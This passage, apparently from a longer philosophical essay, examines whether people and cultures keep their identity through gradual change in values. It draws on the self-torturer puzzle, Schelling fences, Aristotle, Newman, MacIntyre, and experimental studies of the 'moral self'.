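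The self-torturer's preferences form a loop, because he prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first to the last. Andreou, in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2015), distinguishes his problem from that of someone with looped preferences who keeps paying to trade back to where he started. The self-torturer can't return to his starting point at any price.

One reply is that some of his steps increase his pain without his noticing. If every pair of neighbouring settings felt exactly the same, the first and last would feel the same too, because exact sameness is transitive. The blog post *puzzle of self torturer* (2011) concludes that two feelings can differ even when he can't tell them apart. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy proposed a way to detect the difference. The man could describe his pain many times at each setting, and might find that he called one setting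 "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent. He should then expect slightly more pain at the higher setting, and at some point the money would no longer be worth the pain.

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, answer with the case of a smoker. If each cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, then each offers the same trade of pleasure against risk. No cigarette is a worse trade than the one before it, yet a lifetime of smoking can be a terrible one. Their own solution is that a life without much pain is a vague project, like writing a good book. No particular morning's work is necessary for the book, but someone who takes every morning off will not write it. His conduct as a whole is irrational, although no single morning off was. Applied to the town, this would mean that the founders could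 have been replaced even though no single generation replaced them.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, argues that the self-torturer's choices should fit a plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one. White agrees that choosing a stopping point in advance and keeping to it is good advice, but denies that this advice explains the self-torturer's mistake. If he never made a plan and just assumed he would stop in time, he breaks no plan when he ends up at the top setting, yet he has still gone wrong. Blaming him for not planning isn't enough either, since another man without a plan might happen to stop early and avoid the worst of the mistake.

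This works because the self-torturer wants the same things throughout, so at the end he can judge a plan by the concerns he had at the beginning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) likewise separates such puzzles from cases in which someone changes so much that he has no lasting concerns for his choices to serve. The farming town is closer to the second kind of case.

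### Gandhi and the pills

In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes a case in which the steps change the person who judges them. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer. He is then offered a million for a pill that makes him only one per cent less reluctant to kill. This looks like a good deal, since he would still be very peaceful and could give the money to charity. He might decide to take five such pills and stop at 95 per cent of his original reluctance. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth pill cares a little less about pacifism than the original did, and 90 per cent seems acceptable to him.

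If each Gandhi will accept becoming five points more murderous, twenty rounds are enough to remove his reluctance to kill entirely, in exchange for a hundred million dollars. Each round was approved by the Gandhi who entered it, but the original Gandhi approved only of the first, and the outcome horrifies him. The self-torturer at the top setting wishes he had never begun, whereas the last Gandhi has no such regret, so his contentment is no evidence that the series went well. The same is true of the satisfaction that the town's last generation feels when it looks back over the town's history.

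Alexander thinks that real slopes resemble this one when a change in the rules also changes people's opinions about how the rules should change. His example is a church that fears that giving up one traditional practice would weaken its members' respect for tradition and make them more willing to give up others. A first step can also matter without changing anyone's values. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh 2003) discusses legal slopes where an earlier decision lowers the cost of a later one.

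Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence", a dividing line, perhaps an arbitrary one, that a person commits in advance not to cross. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander also gives the example of someone playing a computer game at midnight. Ten more minutes seem worth the lost sleep, and at ten past midnight another ten seem worth it too. But if midnight is the only limit the player can trust himself to keep, he has to choose between stopping then and probably playing all night. With a fence, a person makes one hard choice instead of many easy ones, and he makes it while he still has his original values.

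Fences have the same problem. The 95 per cent Gandhi would like to set his own fence at 90, and the original Gandhi is justified in overruling him only if the original's values deserve to win. Few readers will object when the values are Gandhi's. But if the founders of the farming town had allowed their heirs only two changes, other residents would have got the vote and debtors would have stayed out of prison, while fathers would have kept choosing their daughters' husbands for as long as the fence stood. A fence limits how far a group can move from where it started, even when the change would be good.

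### Slow change and sudden change

Slow change has advantages. When the founders' children gave other residents the vote, some of the founders were still alive to object. The town could stop jailing debtors for a year, see whether creditors still got their money, and reopen the jail if they didn't. Older people had time to explain what a rule was for before the young dropped it. Neighbouring generations could also understand one another. Generation 6 shares five convictions with the founders and five with generation 11, so it could have explained each to the other if it had met both. But these benefits are mostly limited to generations that overlap. A founder who lived in the town for fifty years would have seen about two of the ten changes and had no say in the rest.

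Slow change can also lack these advantages. The self-torturer can try out every setting and may take a thousand weeks to reach the top, but once he moves up, he can never go back. Gandhi could spread his pills over decades, but each pill would still make him less opposed to killing when he decided whether to take the next.

Suppose a second town also jails its debtors because it believes most of them are hiding money. One evening a clerk reads the jail's records aloud at a meeting. Of sixty men jailed, only two had hidden anything, and eleven had died in their cells. People argue until midnight, the jailer and several creditors speak against any change, and the meeting votes to release the debtors in the morning. The town has given up an old belief in a few hours, but opponents of the change had their say, everyone there can explain why the majority changed its mind, and a later meeting could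 reverse the vote.

In a third town, families once gave any hungry traveller a seat at their table. Their children seated travellers at the far end, their grandchildren put them in the kitchen, and the next generation handed them a bowl in the barn. After a hundred years, people leave some bread at the gate when they remember to. Nobody argued that strangers mattered less than before, and nobody objected, experimented or went back, though there was time to do so.

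So the advantages of slow change come from what people do with the time, and a town can gain most of them in one long evening or still lack them after a century. Some of them do take time. People at the meeting could not know how lenders would respond to an open jail until several harvests had passed, and waiting a week might have shown whether the records had persuaded them or only the clerk's voice. But delay also does harm, and in that town it would have harmed the men in the cells.

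Gradual change can also make people less likely to object, for the reason Hume gave. No one quarrels with his neighbours over whether a stranger sits at the near or far end of a table. If someone had proposed in the first year that the town stop feeding travellers, the other families would probably have shouted him down.

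## Continuity of cultures and traditions

A man who changes his convictions still exists afterwards. Premise 3 of the argument from small steps is that the same is true of a culture. But the last generation of the farming town shares none of the founders' convictions, and no founder is still alive, so anyone who calls it the same town has to point to something else that lasted. For premise 3 to be true, something in a culture must preserve its identity through change, as memory and character do for a person.

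### What keeps a city the same

In *Politics*, Aristotle asks when a city is still the same city. He thinks we need an answer to judge some disputes over unpaid debts. Democrats who had overthrown a tyrant, for example, sometimes refused to honour his contracts on the ground that he, not the city, had made them.

Aristotle argues that a city remains the same chiefly when its constitution does, even if its inhabitants are entirely different, because a city is a partnership of citizens in a constitution. Sharing a location is not enough, since a wall around the whole Peloponnese would not make it one city. Descent seems a better test, because people might call a city the same as long as the same stock of people lives there, just as they call a river the same although its water always flows away. But Aristotle prefers to compare a city to a chorus, since the same singers form a different chorus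 when they change from tragedy to comedy. He treats whether a new regime should pay the old one's debts as a separate question.

Aristotle's test gives an odd result for the farming town. He calls a constitution an oligarchy if a few people rule and a democracy if the people as a whole do. The founders let only church members vote. When their children gave other residents the vote, they arguably turned one kind of constitution into the other. By Aristotle's test, the founders' city would then have ended after a single generation, even though nine of its ten convictions survived. Losing the belief that God had called them there would not have ended it. The test is a reasonable way to date the end of a regime but a poor guide to whether what the founders cared about survived.

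Defining identity by descent has its own problems. Aristotle points out that if a citizen must be the child of citizens, a city's first founders were not citizens. Descent can also continue when nearly everything else is lost. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel 2025) mentions the philosopher Jonathan Lear's account of Plenty Coups, a leader of the Crow, a Native American people. He outlived the moral world he had grown up in, although his people survived. An institution can likewise continue without its founders' beliefs. The First Parish in Plymouth has the Pilgrims' records, but a congregation could keep its records and believe nothing that its founders wrote in them.

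According to *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre defines a tradition as an argument extended through time about authoritative texts and voices. Its members can disagree about a great deal, as long as they are still arguing with the same predecessors. A great-granddaughter who rejected several of the founders' ten convictions, and could say what was wrong with their reasons, would therefore still belong to their tradition. Sharing all ten by coincidence, as a village on another continent might, would not be enough to belong.

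### Newman on development and corruption

The theologian John Henry Newman wrote *An Essay on the Development of Christian Doctrine* (1845) just before he became a Roman Catholic. The Catholic Church of his day taught much that the first Christians had never spelled out, and Protestants called these additions corruptions. Newman needed a way to tell growth from decay. His chapter *Genuine Developments Contrasted with Corruptions* (Newman Reader) begins by comparing doctrine to a living body. It defines corruption as the breaking up of something alive, so a stone can be crushed but not corrupted. Newman then gives seven "notes", or signs, of a faithful development.

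Many Christian abolitionists argued against slavery from beliefs their churches had long held. An imaginary church can illustrate how the notes apply to such an argument. The church has always taught that God made every human being in his image and that people should treat others as they want to be treated. It has also taught that a master who feeds his slaves and lets them worship does no wrong. A preacher argues that nobody can consistently believe all these teachings. After forty years of dispute, the church expels members who refuse to free their slaves.

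| Newman's note | What a faithful development needs | The church that turns against slavery |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation of type | The same basic character, as a grown animal keeps the build it was born with | It still worships the same God and holds its members to scripture |
| Continuity of principles | The same general rules by which the teaching has always grown | It still works out how to treat people from what scripture implies |
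| Power of assimilation | The ability to absorb outside ideas and make them its own | It takes talk of natural rights from philosophers and restates it as what people owe to God's image |
| Logical sequence | A later teaching that looks like a consequence of the earlier one | If masters would not accept being sold themselves, they may not sell others |
| Anticipation of its future | Early, isolated hints of the later teaching | One of the first members freed his slaves and gave this reason |
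| Conservative action upon its past | An addition that protects what came before | It strengthens two old teachings and reverses a third |
| Chronic vigour | Lasting energy, since corruption is soon over | Nobody can tell for several generations |

The first note allows for great changes in appearance. Newman says a butterfly is the development of the grub but not its image. A small change in appearance can also hide a large one in substance. Augustus kept the offices of the Roman Republic and held several himself, but he ruled as a monarch. Three centuries later Diocletian put on a diadem and surrounded himself with a court, which looked like a revolution but changed little. Counting the convictions that two generations share would therefore miss much of what Newman cares about. He doesn't trust instinctive reactions either. Saint Peter was shocked when God told him to eat unclean animals,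 although his own faith already implied the command. The town founders' horror at Sunday dancing may be no more reliable.

In discussing the second note, Newman distinguishes doctrines, which concern facts, from the more general principles by which people develop them. He thinks a faithful development keeps both. As one example of a group that kept only its principle, he says that Calvinists became Unitarians by following the principle of private judgement. This is close to the history of Plymouth. If he is right, the First Parish kept the Pilgrims' way of deciding what to believe, while the Church of the Pilgrimage kept more of their doctrines.

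The sixth note is the hardest for abolition to meet. A true development, in Newman's words, "corroborates, not corrects" the teaching it comes from, and one that merely contradicts and reverses earlier teaching is certainly corrupt. The imaginary church did correct itself. Its best defence is Newman's account of religious conversion, in which a convert mostly gains truths and drops his old errors indirectly, by accepting the truths opposed to them. The church could likewise say that it stopped tolerating slavery because it had come to take God's image seriously. But this defence works only if the tolerance was never central to its teaching, and a slaveholding member would say that it was. The note can't settle their dispute, because they have to agree on what was central before they can apply it.

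Passing all seven of Newman's tests would not make a teaching true. Newman argues that Lutheranism turned by orderly steps into the unbelief of some of its modern heirs. He takes the orderliness as proof that this unbelief was a faithful development of Luther's original idea, even though he thinks the result was terrible.

### MacIntyre on traditions in crisis

Newman's notes suit a growing tradition, while MacIntyre is more interested in traditions that have stopped making progress. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he followed his best-known book, *After Virtue* (1981), with two books on the role of traditions in judgements of truth and falsity.

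Both people and traditions can get stuck in what MacIntyre calls an epistemological crisis. In an example from *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* (MacIntyre, 2012), a man who believed that his employers and colleagues valued him highly is suddenly fired. He loses that belief and no longer knows how to interpret years of friendly remarks. A tradition is in a similar position when its usual methods stop solving its problems by its own standards and keep exposing new inconsistencies.

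In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre sets three requirements for a position that would resolve such a crisis. It must systematically solve the problems that had defeated the tradition. It must explain why the tradition could not solve them. And it must do both in a way that shows some fundamental continuity with the shared beliefs that had defined the tradition until then. The fired man would need to meet the second requirement too, because "They never liked me" explains why he lost his job but not why he received the compliments.

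Suppose the imaginary church cannot say whether a master may sell a baptized woman away from her children, because each answer contradicts one of its own teachings. The abolitionists remove the difficulty by answering that nobody may own her. They can also explain the earlier failure: members had read advice to slaves in a pagan empire as approval of slavery, and those who owned slaves stood to lose a good deal of money if they gave up that reading. Finally, the abolitionists rely throughout on the belief that people are made in God's image. A reformer who persuaded the members to forget scripture because hired labour was cheaper might free just as many people, but he would fail the third requirement. C. S. Lewis drew a similar line between reform from within a moral tradition and reform from outside it.

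MacIntyre does not think anyone can judge such changes from outside every tradition. In a passage that Mars Hill Audio quotes, he holds that standards of justification emerge from a history and are justified by remedying the defects of earlier standards in the same tradition. But some crises are never resolved this way. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* points out that a tradition can fail, so leaving it for another is not always irrational.

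### Do the winners always pass?

Both tests look too easy for the winning side to pass. If the slaveholders had won in the imaginary church, their theologians could have cited the slaves in Abraham's household and the letter in which Paul sends Onesimus back to his master. They could also have explained the crisis by saying that foreign philosophy had confused the young. Newman concedes part of the objection. He says that people develop ideas step by step without foreseeing where they lead, and that the logical order appears only afterwards. He also admits that people have sometimes invented stories in which a great man's boyhood foreshadows his career.

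Winners can also choose whose arguments to remember. *Moral change* (Heng, 2024) reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson disputes the view that Britain and France led the way in ending slavery, because Haiti abolished it well before many Western countries. If a British historian traced abolition entirely to British sermons, the account could pass Newman's tests and still get the causes wrong.

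The best reply is to apply the tests only to evidence from before anyone knew the outcome. This evidence can show whether the reformers argued from texts that their opponents also accepted, whether the opponents admitted that there was a difficulty, and whether anyone saw the change coming. Newman says that Thomas Harding, a Catholic who disputed with the Anglican bishop John Jewel three centuries before Newman wrote, guessed that Calvinism would turn into Unitarianism. Harding could not have been influenced by hindsight, and he had no wish to give Unitarians a respectable ancestry. In the imaginary church, the minutes of an early meeting at which a slaveholding elder admitted that he could not answer the preacher would be better evidence than any number of forerunners that historians discovered later.

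This reply makes the tests harder to pass, but more than one side could still pass them. The slaveholders might also have argued from shared texts and raised difficulties for their opponents. If so, both sides continued the church, and we still have to decide on other grounds which side was right about slavery.

### How values change in a population

Newman and MacIntyre often write as if a tradition were a single mind that changes over time. Nickel uses the term "Simple Change Model" for the related idea that a society changes its values when the great majority of its members drop one set and adopt another. On this model, a society that prized chastity comes to prize sexual freedom because most of its members do.

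Nickel describes two patterns that the model leaves out. In emergent change, people acquire values for a new activity without giving any up. His example is Jones, a teenager in Sacramento in the 1990s who discovers the internet and comes to care about open access. Jones had no earlier view on the subject, and the values of his parents, who do not understand computers, have not changed. In differential change, groups within one society move in different directions. The usual story of the sexual revolution does not fit many evangelicals and African Americans. Black Americans had only recently, and insecurely, regained control over having children after slavery, and for them the Pill arrived alongside forced sterilization and a stigma on Black fertility. Different parts of a society can therefore have different claims to continue its past.

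The more direct rival to the Simple Change Model is generational turnover, Inglehart's view that values change mainly because the young replace the old. Such change tends to be slow. Van de Poel reports the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's claim that a culture takes 50 to 100 years to change its values unless something extreme happens, though other studies have found faster change on Hofstede's own measures. Adults can also change their values without noticing. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants, whom Nickel discusses, absorbed racist and homophobic attitudes while growing up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s. He later lost them but cannot recall any moment when he gave them up.

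Some moral changes seem too fast to be explained by generational turnover. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah calls a moral revolution "a large change in a small time", and his examples include the end of duelling in Britain and of foot-binding in China. *Recent Work on Moral Revolutions*, a survey by Klenk, O'Neill and colleagues, found no agreement that revolutions must be quick. The philosopher Robert Baker allows for many generations between the first dissident and a change in how people behave. Klenk and colleagues suggest that a revolution may develop slowly before it suddenly changes conduct.

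Continuity depends less on the speed of a revolution than on whether its two sides can still argue with each other. Baker holds that they typically cannot, because the new outlook brings its own criteria, which have no common measure with the old ones. Such a revolution fails MacIntyre's third requirement, and the new outlook replaces the old one. The end of duelling shows that not all revolutions are like this. On Appiah's account, gentlemen quickly stopped fighting duels when they came to understand honour differently, so they rejected an old practice on the basis of a value they already held.

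### From 80 per cent to 20 by three routes

On an imaginary island with 1,000 adults, 800 believe that land should never leave the family that farms it. A later survey finds that only 20 per cent of the island's adults believe this. The change could have happened in at least three ways.

The first is persuasion. A run of droughts leaves some families with more land than they can work and their neighbours with none. The islanders argue about it for ten years, and 600 of the 800 change their minds.

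The second is turnover, in which nobody changes their mind. Each year the 20 oldest adults die and 20 young ones take their place, and only one in ten of the new adults holds the old belief. If opinion was evenly spread across ages at the start, and *r* is the share of the original adults who have died, support for the old belief is 0.8(1 − *r*) + 0.1*r*. This falls to 0.2 when *r* is 6/7, after about 43 years.

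The third is conquest. An army lands with 3,000 settlers, none of whom holds the belief. The island now has 4,000 adults, and the same 800 people make up 20 per cent of them.

| | Persuasion | Turnover | Conquest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults at the end | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Original adults still there | 1,000 | about 143 | 1,000 |
| Original adults who changed their minds | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Support at the end | 20% | 20% | 20% |

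Klenk and colleagues quote the philosopher Dan Lowe, who defines a moral revolution as a substantial majority of a society coming to accept a general moral belief that a substantial majority used to reject. Persuasion and turnover both qualify if rejecting the old rule counts as such a belief. The definition assumes that the society stays the same one throughout, so conquest qualifies only if the islanders and settlers together are the same society as before.

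The persuaded islanders have the strongest claim to continuity because they can explain what the old rule was for, perhaps to keep creditors from breaking up farms, and why it stopped working. The young in the second case have a nearly equal claim if they heard their parents' arguments for the old rule and answered them. If they grew up at boarding schools on the mainland and never heard those arguments, their claim rests on little more than descent.

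The settlers never took part in the argument, and support among the original islanders is still 80 per cent. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes MacIntyre's real case of this kind, in which someone in Ireland in 1700 can live among both the native Irish and the English planters. He must call one town Doire Colmcille, after Saint Columba, when he is with the Irish, and Londonderry when he is with the English. Each name implies a claim about whose town it is, and MacIntyre thinks there was no neutral name.

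Aristotle's test could rank the cases differently. The city would remain the same if the settlers joined the island's old council and kept its rules, but the persuaded islanders would have founded a new city if they abolished the council. Time can also strengthen a conqueror's claim to continue a tradition. The settlers' grandchildren might marry islanders and take up the old dispute about land as their own. Normans and English merged in a similar way after the Norman Conquest, which Parfit used to illustrate survival by degrees. The grandchildren would then continue the island's tradition, even though the islanders never chose to let the settlers in.

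### Where persons and cultures differ

A republic's members overlap in time, unlike the stages of a life, so Hume's comparison of the soul to a republic gives premise 3 less support than it seems to. Parfit's young Russian relied on a document and a promise because he could not be present when his older self asked to be released. A founder of the farming town could go to the meeting and argue with her son. This check on a culture's changes, which a single life lacks, lasts only while the generations overlap, and once the last founder dies, the town also has to rely on documents and promises.

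A culture also contains people who disagreed from the beginning. A person can be torn between two views, but has only one life in which to act on them. On the island, 200 of the 1,000 adults had always thought that families should be free to sell. The later majority agrees with that minority and disagrees with the other 800, so it is hard to say which view represented the island's own values. Parfit imagined surgery that divides a person in two, but a lasting disagreement can actually divide a culture, as it did in Plymouth in 1801, when some of the church's members left.

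The most important difference between a person and a culture is that a person will experience their own future. The woman in Steuwer's example dreads torture after she develops Alzheimer's disease because it will happen to her, whatever she has forgotten by then. A town's founders may care very much what becomes of it, but they will not be there to enjoy it or suffer from it. A man has reason to fear his future pain even if he will have lost his ideals by then, but once a town has lost its convictions, its institutions and its argument with its founders, only a place and a line of ancestors remain. Premise 3 therefore fails on the reading of "what matters" that made premise 1 safest, and a culture's claim to continuity has to rest on its values, institutions or arguments.

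The same difference affects what counts as a gain. A student who lives on bread and soup for five years may benefit from it himself at forty, but the debtors who died in the founders' jail gained nothing when the grandchildren decided to open it.

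## The moral self: how people judge identity when character changes

Most people who heard the farming town's story would decide at once whether it was still the same town, without consulting Aristotle or Newman. They make similar judgments about people, such as a relative who has started drinking. Psychologists and philosophers have run experiments to find out what these judgments depend on. In most of these experiments, participants gave more weight to morals than to memories, and were more likely to say that someone was "no longer the same" after a change for the worse than after a change for the better.

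### Morals and memories

Philosophers who follow John Locke hold that memory makes someone the same person over time, and early experiments seemed to support this view. As Everett, Skorburg and Livingston report in *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, participants read about doctors who moved the brain of a man named Jim into a new body. Participants tended to say that the patient was still Jim if his memories survived the operation, but not if he lost them.

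Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols (2014) compared memory with other parts of the mind in five experiments. Participants read about a character named Jim, who in some descriptions became a psychopath and in others became shy, forgot how to ride a bicycle, wanted to give up smoking or could no longer see colour. They rated him as more of a different person after the moral changes than after any of the others. In one experiment, each participant read that Jim had lost a single faculty in a car accident. According to the philosopher Joshua Knobe's *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, people tended to agree that he was still Jim if he had lost his memories, desires or perceptual abilities, but to disagree if he had lost his moral conscience.

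Some of these comparisons are uneven, since becoming a psychopath is a bigger change than becoming shy. But in one description Jim could remember nothing from before his accident, which is also a very big change, and the moral changes still had a greater effect on people's judgments of his identity.

In 2015 Strohminger and Nichols asked 248 relatives and carers of patients how much the patient still seemed like the same person. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, which can damage moral behaviour; Alzheimer's disease, which mainly attacks memory; or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which impairs movement. The families of patients with frontotemporal dementia were the most likely to see a different person. Everett and colleagues caution that patients differ in their symptoms and in how ill they are, so the researchers had less control than they would with an invented story. But these families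 were judging changes they had seen in someone they knew, not an imagined transplant.

Other researchers have found that children aged eight to ten and Buddhist monks in India also treat morals as more important to identity than memories. Psychopaths are the only group Everett and colleagues know of that does not. In six further studies, people judged that someone who had become addicted to drugs was closer to "a completely different person" than to the same one, largely because they assumed addiction had worsened his character.

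### Changes for the better

Nearly all of these people had lost something good, so their stories can't show whether any large moral change seems to end a person or only a change for the worse. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, used a famous case to separate these possibilities. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron rod through the head of Phineas Gage, a railway worker. He survived, but was reportedly so much crueller afterwards that friends and family said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often cite him as evidence that a big enough change of character breaks personal identity.

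Tobia gave 140 people one of two versions of the story. In the first, Phineas is extremely kind and enjoys helping people before the accident, and is extremely cruel afterwards. In the second, he starts out cruel and becomes kind. Participants then read that Art thinks Phineas is the same person with some changes, while Bart thinks Phineas no longer exists and the survivor is somebody else. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart), the average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. The change was equally large in both stories, so its direction must have made the difference. Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so even people who read about the cruel Phineas leaned, on average, towards saying that he was still the same man.

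Tobia also reversed Parfit's story of the Russian nobleman, so that the young man wants to keep the land from the peasants and the old man wants to give it to them. Another 140 people were again more inclined to see the old man as a different person in the original story, where his ideals fade. This result is harder to interpret, because Bart now also held that the wife must keep her promise. Siding with Bart gives the peasants the land in the original story, while siding with Art gives it to them in the reversed one. Participants who simply wanted the peasants to have the land would have produced the same pattern without any view about identity.

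Later studies disagree about whether the direction of moral change matters. Molouki and Bartels (2017) found that moral improvement disrupts perceived identity less than moral decline, and that decline is especially disruptive when people had expected to improve. Most people hope to become better with age, so someone who gets worse falls short of an expectation as well as losing a trait. But Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols found that moral changes in either direction threatened identity equally, whether participants thought about themselves or others. Everett and colleagues found that the effect depended on the relationship, with people seeing a friend as more of a different person after moral decline and an enemy as more of a different person after moral improvement.

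Judgements of identity that depend on the direction of change can also be hard to reconcile. Tobia's example is *Flowers for Algernon*, a novel in which surgery makes Charlie Gordon, a man with an intellectual disability, extremely intelligent for a time. One critic describes the brilliant Charlie as the real one, whom his disability had held back, while another treats his later decline as a kind of death. If both are right, Charlie remains the same person after the surgery but not after the decline, even though he is very alike before the surgery and after the decline.

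### Nations, bands and a physics paper

In *Normative judgments and individual essence*, De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2017) tested whether the same asymmetry appears with things other than people. They wrote stories about a nation, a university, a rock band, a medical conference and a physics paper. In the first, most regions of a small country called Bellshore teach people to speak their minds in public, while others teach them to discriminate against anyone different. Over the years, policies change until most regions teach discrimination. Other participants read a version in which the change goes the other way. Similarly, the band either gives up its moving songs for superficial, commercial ones or does the opposite.

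Each participant read one story and rated whether the thing was still the same afterwards. The table shows these ratings next to Tobia's. A higher rating means stronger agreement that the original no longer exists.

| Experiment | Participants | Change for the worse | Change for the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobia, Phineas Gage | 140 | 3.26 | 2.61 |
| Tobia, Russian nobleman | 140 | 3.63 | 2.85 |
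| De Freitas and colleagues, first study | 234 | 5.67 | 4.99 |
| De Freitas and colleagues, repetition | 216 | 5.58 | 4.58 |

The gap is between about two-thirds of a point and one point on a seven-point scale. De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues (2014), in *The good ship Theseus*, had already found a gap of about one point among 237 people, with less tightly controlled stories. Readers of these stories mostly said identity had changed even when things improved, whereas Tobia's readers mostly said it had not. So the direction of change shifts people's answers a little, but their baseline depends on other features of the case.

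Another experiment in the series compared how people with different values judged the same changes. De Freitas and colleagues asked 244 people about a scout club that drops or extends its compulsory lessons on being a good Christian, and about a conference that shifts its focus to either climate change or military technology. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that the organization was no longer the same after a liberal change, and liberals were more likely to say so after a conservative one.

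The asymmetry was no stronger for things that people considered more like a person, so it seems to be a general habit of judgement that applies to nations as much as to people. This habit may explain why premise 3 of the argument from small steps, that what holds for a person holds for a culture, feels so natural, but it is not evidence that the premise is true.

### Essence, purpose and two senses of a name

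De Freitas and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to people's beliefs about what is essential to a thing. People tend to believe that others have a morally good "true self", even if it doesn't show. On this view, a cruel man who becomes kind reveals his true self, while a kind man who becomes cruel loses it. People seem to think of bands and universities in a similar way.

To test this, the researchers told 640 people about an imaginary institute in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Half read that its "real essence" was academic, and half that it was Nazi. A new rector then abolished either the academic or the Nazi courses. People told that the essence was academic rated the institute's identity as more disrupted when it became wholly Nazi (6.00) than when it became wholly academic (4.45). Among those told that the essence was Nazi, the order was reversed,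 with ratings of 4.04 when it became wholly Nazi and 5.46 when it became wholly academic. This counts against the idea that people say "it isn't the same" only to express disapproval, because disapproval would have produced the same order in both groups. But participants who had just read what the institute's real essence was had almost been told the answer. In a pilot study with milder traits, the reversal was too weak to be statistically significant.

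Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, propose that people judge whether a thing still exists by whether it still serves its purpose. They added two endings to the story of the institute. In one, the rector ends all teaching and turns the institute into an organization that helps Jews escape the genocide. In the other, he turns it into a chemical weapons laboratory. On a scale where higher numbers mean that the old institute still exists, 293 people gave an average of 4.24 when it went on teaching something and 2.75 when it stopped. Whether the change was good or bad made less difference (3.83 against 3.15).

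Rose and colleagues repeated the comparison with a band, a physics paper and a hedge trimmer that ends up inside a sculpture. They then used an algorithm to find the causal diagram that best fitted the answers for each object. In all four diagrams, only judgements about purpose led directly to judgements about identity. However, in an ordinary regression for the band, moral evaluation still had an effect of its own. The size of the change may also explain part of the result, since a school that becomes a weapons laboratory has changed more than one that drops half its courses.

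Rose and colleagues did not test judgments about persons, whose purpose is harder to name than a tool's. Values still play a role in their proposal, because they suspect that people read good purposes into things and so see an improvement as helping a thing serve its purpose. The town's founders and their heirs could both judge by purpose and still disagree, because they would have different views of what the town was for.

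Knobe's explanation starts from words that have two sets of criteria. If a physics professor runs experiments and publishes papers but ignores any evidence against her pet theory, people will say that she is a scientist in one sense but, in a deeper sense, not truly a scientist at all. They accept similar remarks about friends and poems, but "there is a sense in which she is not a second cousin at all" makes no sense to them. Knobe thinks that a person's name can work like "scientist", both picking out a particular person and standing for what that person is "really all about".

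Knobe asked 205 people whether the man after the accident is clearly still Phineas in one sense but ultimately "not truly Phineas at all". Agreement averaged 5.5 out of 7 when Phineas had become cruel and 4.6 when he had become kind. This combined statement drew more support than Bart's plain claim that Phineas is gone. Knobe explains the lower figure by saying that people disagree about the Phineas who started out cruel. Some think cruelty was what he was all about, while others think the accident let out something better in him. On this account, people who say of Parfit's Russian that "it isn't even really him any more" are reproaching him for falling short of himself, which makes sense only if he still exists.

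### Similarity or identity?

In his account, Knobe concedes a good deal to the critics of this research. In 2018 the psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom argued that the experiments measure how similar people think someone is to his earlier self, not whether they think he is numerically the same person. If a man loses his conscience, people still think that his passport is valid and that he owes his debts.

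Unlike English, Lithuanian has separate phrases for the two senses of "the same". *Tas pats* means one and the same thing, and *toks pats* means the same in kind. When Renatas Berniūnas and Vilius Dranseika explained the difference to Lithuanian participants, significantly more of them agreed that a man who had lost his memories was the same person. The study concerned memory, but this ambiguity can affect any experiment that simply asks whether someone is "the same".

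De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues, in *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, answer that similarity can't explain the asymmetry, because a kind man who turns cruel changes exactly as much as a cruel man who turns kind. They also think that Gage's family meant what they said, and that passports and taxes follow legal identity, which can differ from personal identity. In a rejoinder, Starmans and Bloom accept the asymmetry and even the explanation that appeals to a good true self, but deny that it bears on whether anyone has ceased to exist. Kindness may be the most important thing about Bob, but that doesn't mean he disappears when he stops being kind. They compare "no longer Gage" with "I'm not myself today", which nobody takes literally. And legal identity does partly depend on beliefs about who someone is. If surgeons put Fred's brain into the dead Bob's body, for example,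 the law would not go on treating the patient as Bob.

Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to settle whether people see a changed loved one as a different person or as the same person, only less similar, by asking about obligations. People owe things to their mothers that they do not owe to strangers, and these obligations last however much their mothers change. If participants thought that a loved one was still the same person, their sense of duty should stay as it was.

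In the first study, 290 Americans each imagined that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them. Depending on the version of the story, both patients were then psychologically unchanged, had lost all their memories or had lost their moral conscience. When participants were asked which patient was their loved one, 18 per cent answered "neither" if there was no psychological change, 32 per cent if the patients had lost their memories and 40 per cent if they had lost their conscience. Both patients then fell ill, and there was medicine for only one. The share of participants who would save neither was 7 per cent with no psychological change, 5 per cent after the loss of memories and 23 per cent after the loss of conscience.

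In the second study, 288 people said whom they would take home and nurse, and the effect on identity did not appear. "Neither" was about equally common in all three groups, and people felt no less duty towards a patient without a conscience than towards one without memories. The two studies were almost identical, so the result surprised Everett and colleagues, who could not explain it. They still conclude that people have both identity and similarity in mind when they answer.

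Even the first study is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a sense of duty can shrink for reasons unrelated to identity. A son may feel he owes less to a mother who has turned viciously on her family, without doubting that she is his mother. The patients without a conscience showed no emotion when the scientist threatened to torture people they had once loved, which is a good reason not to want to live with one of them.

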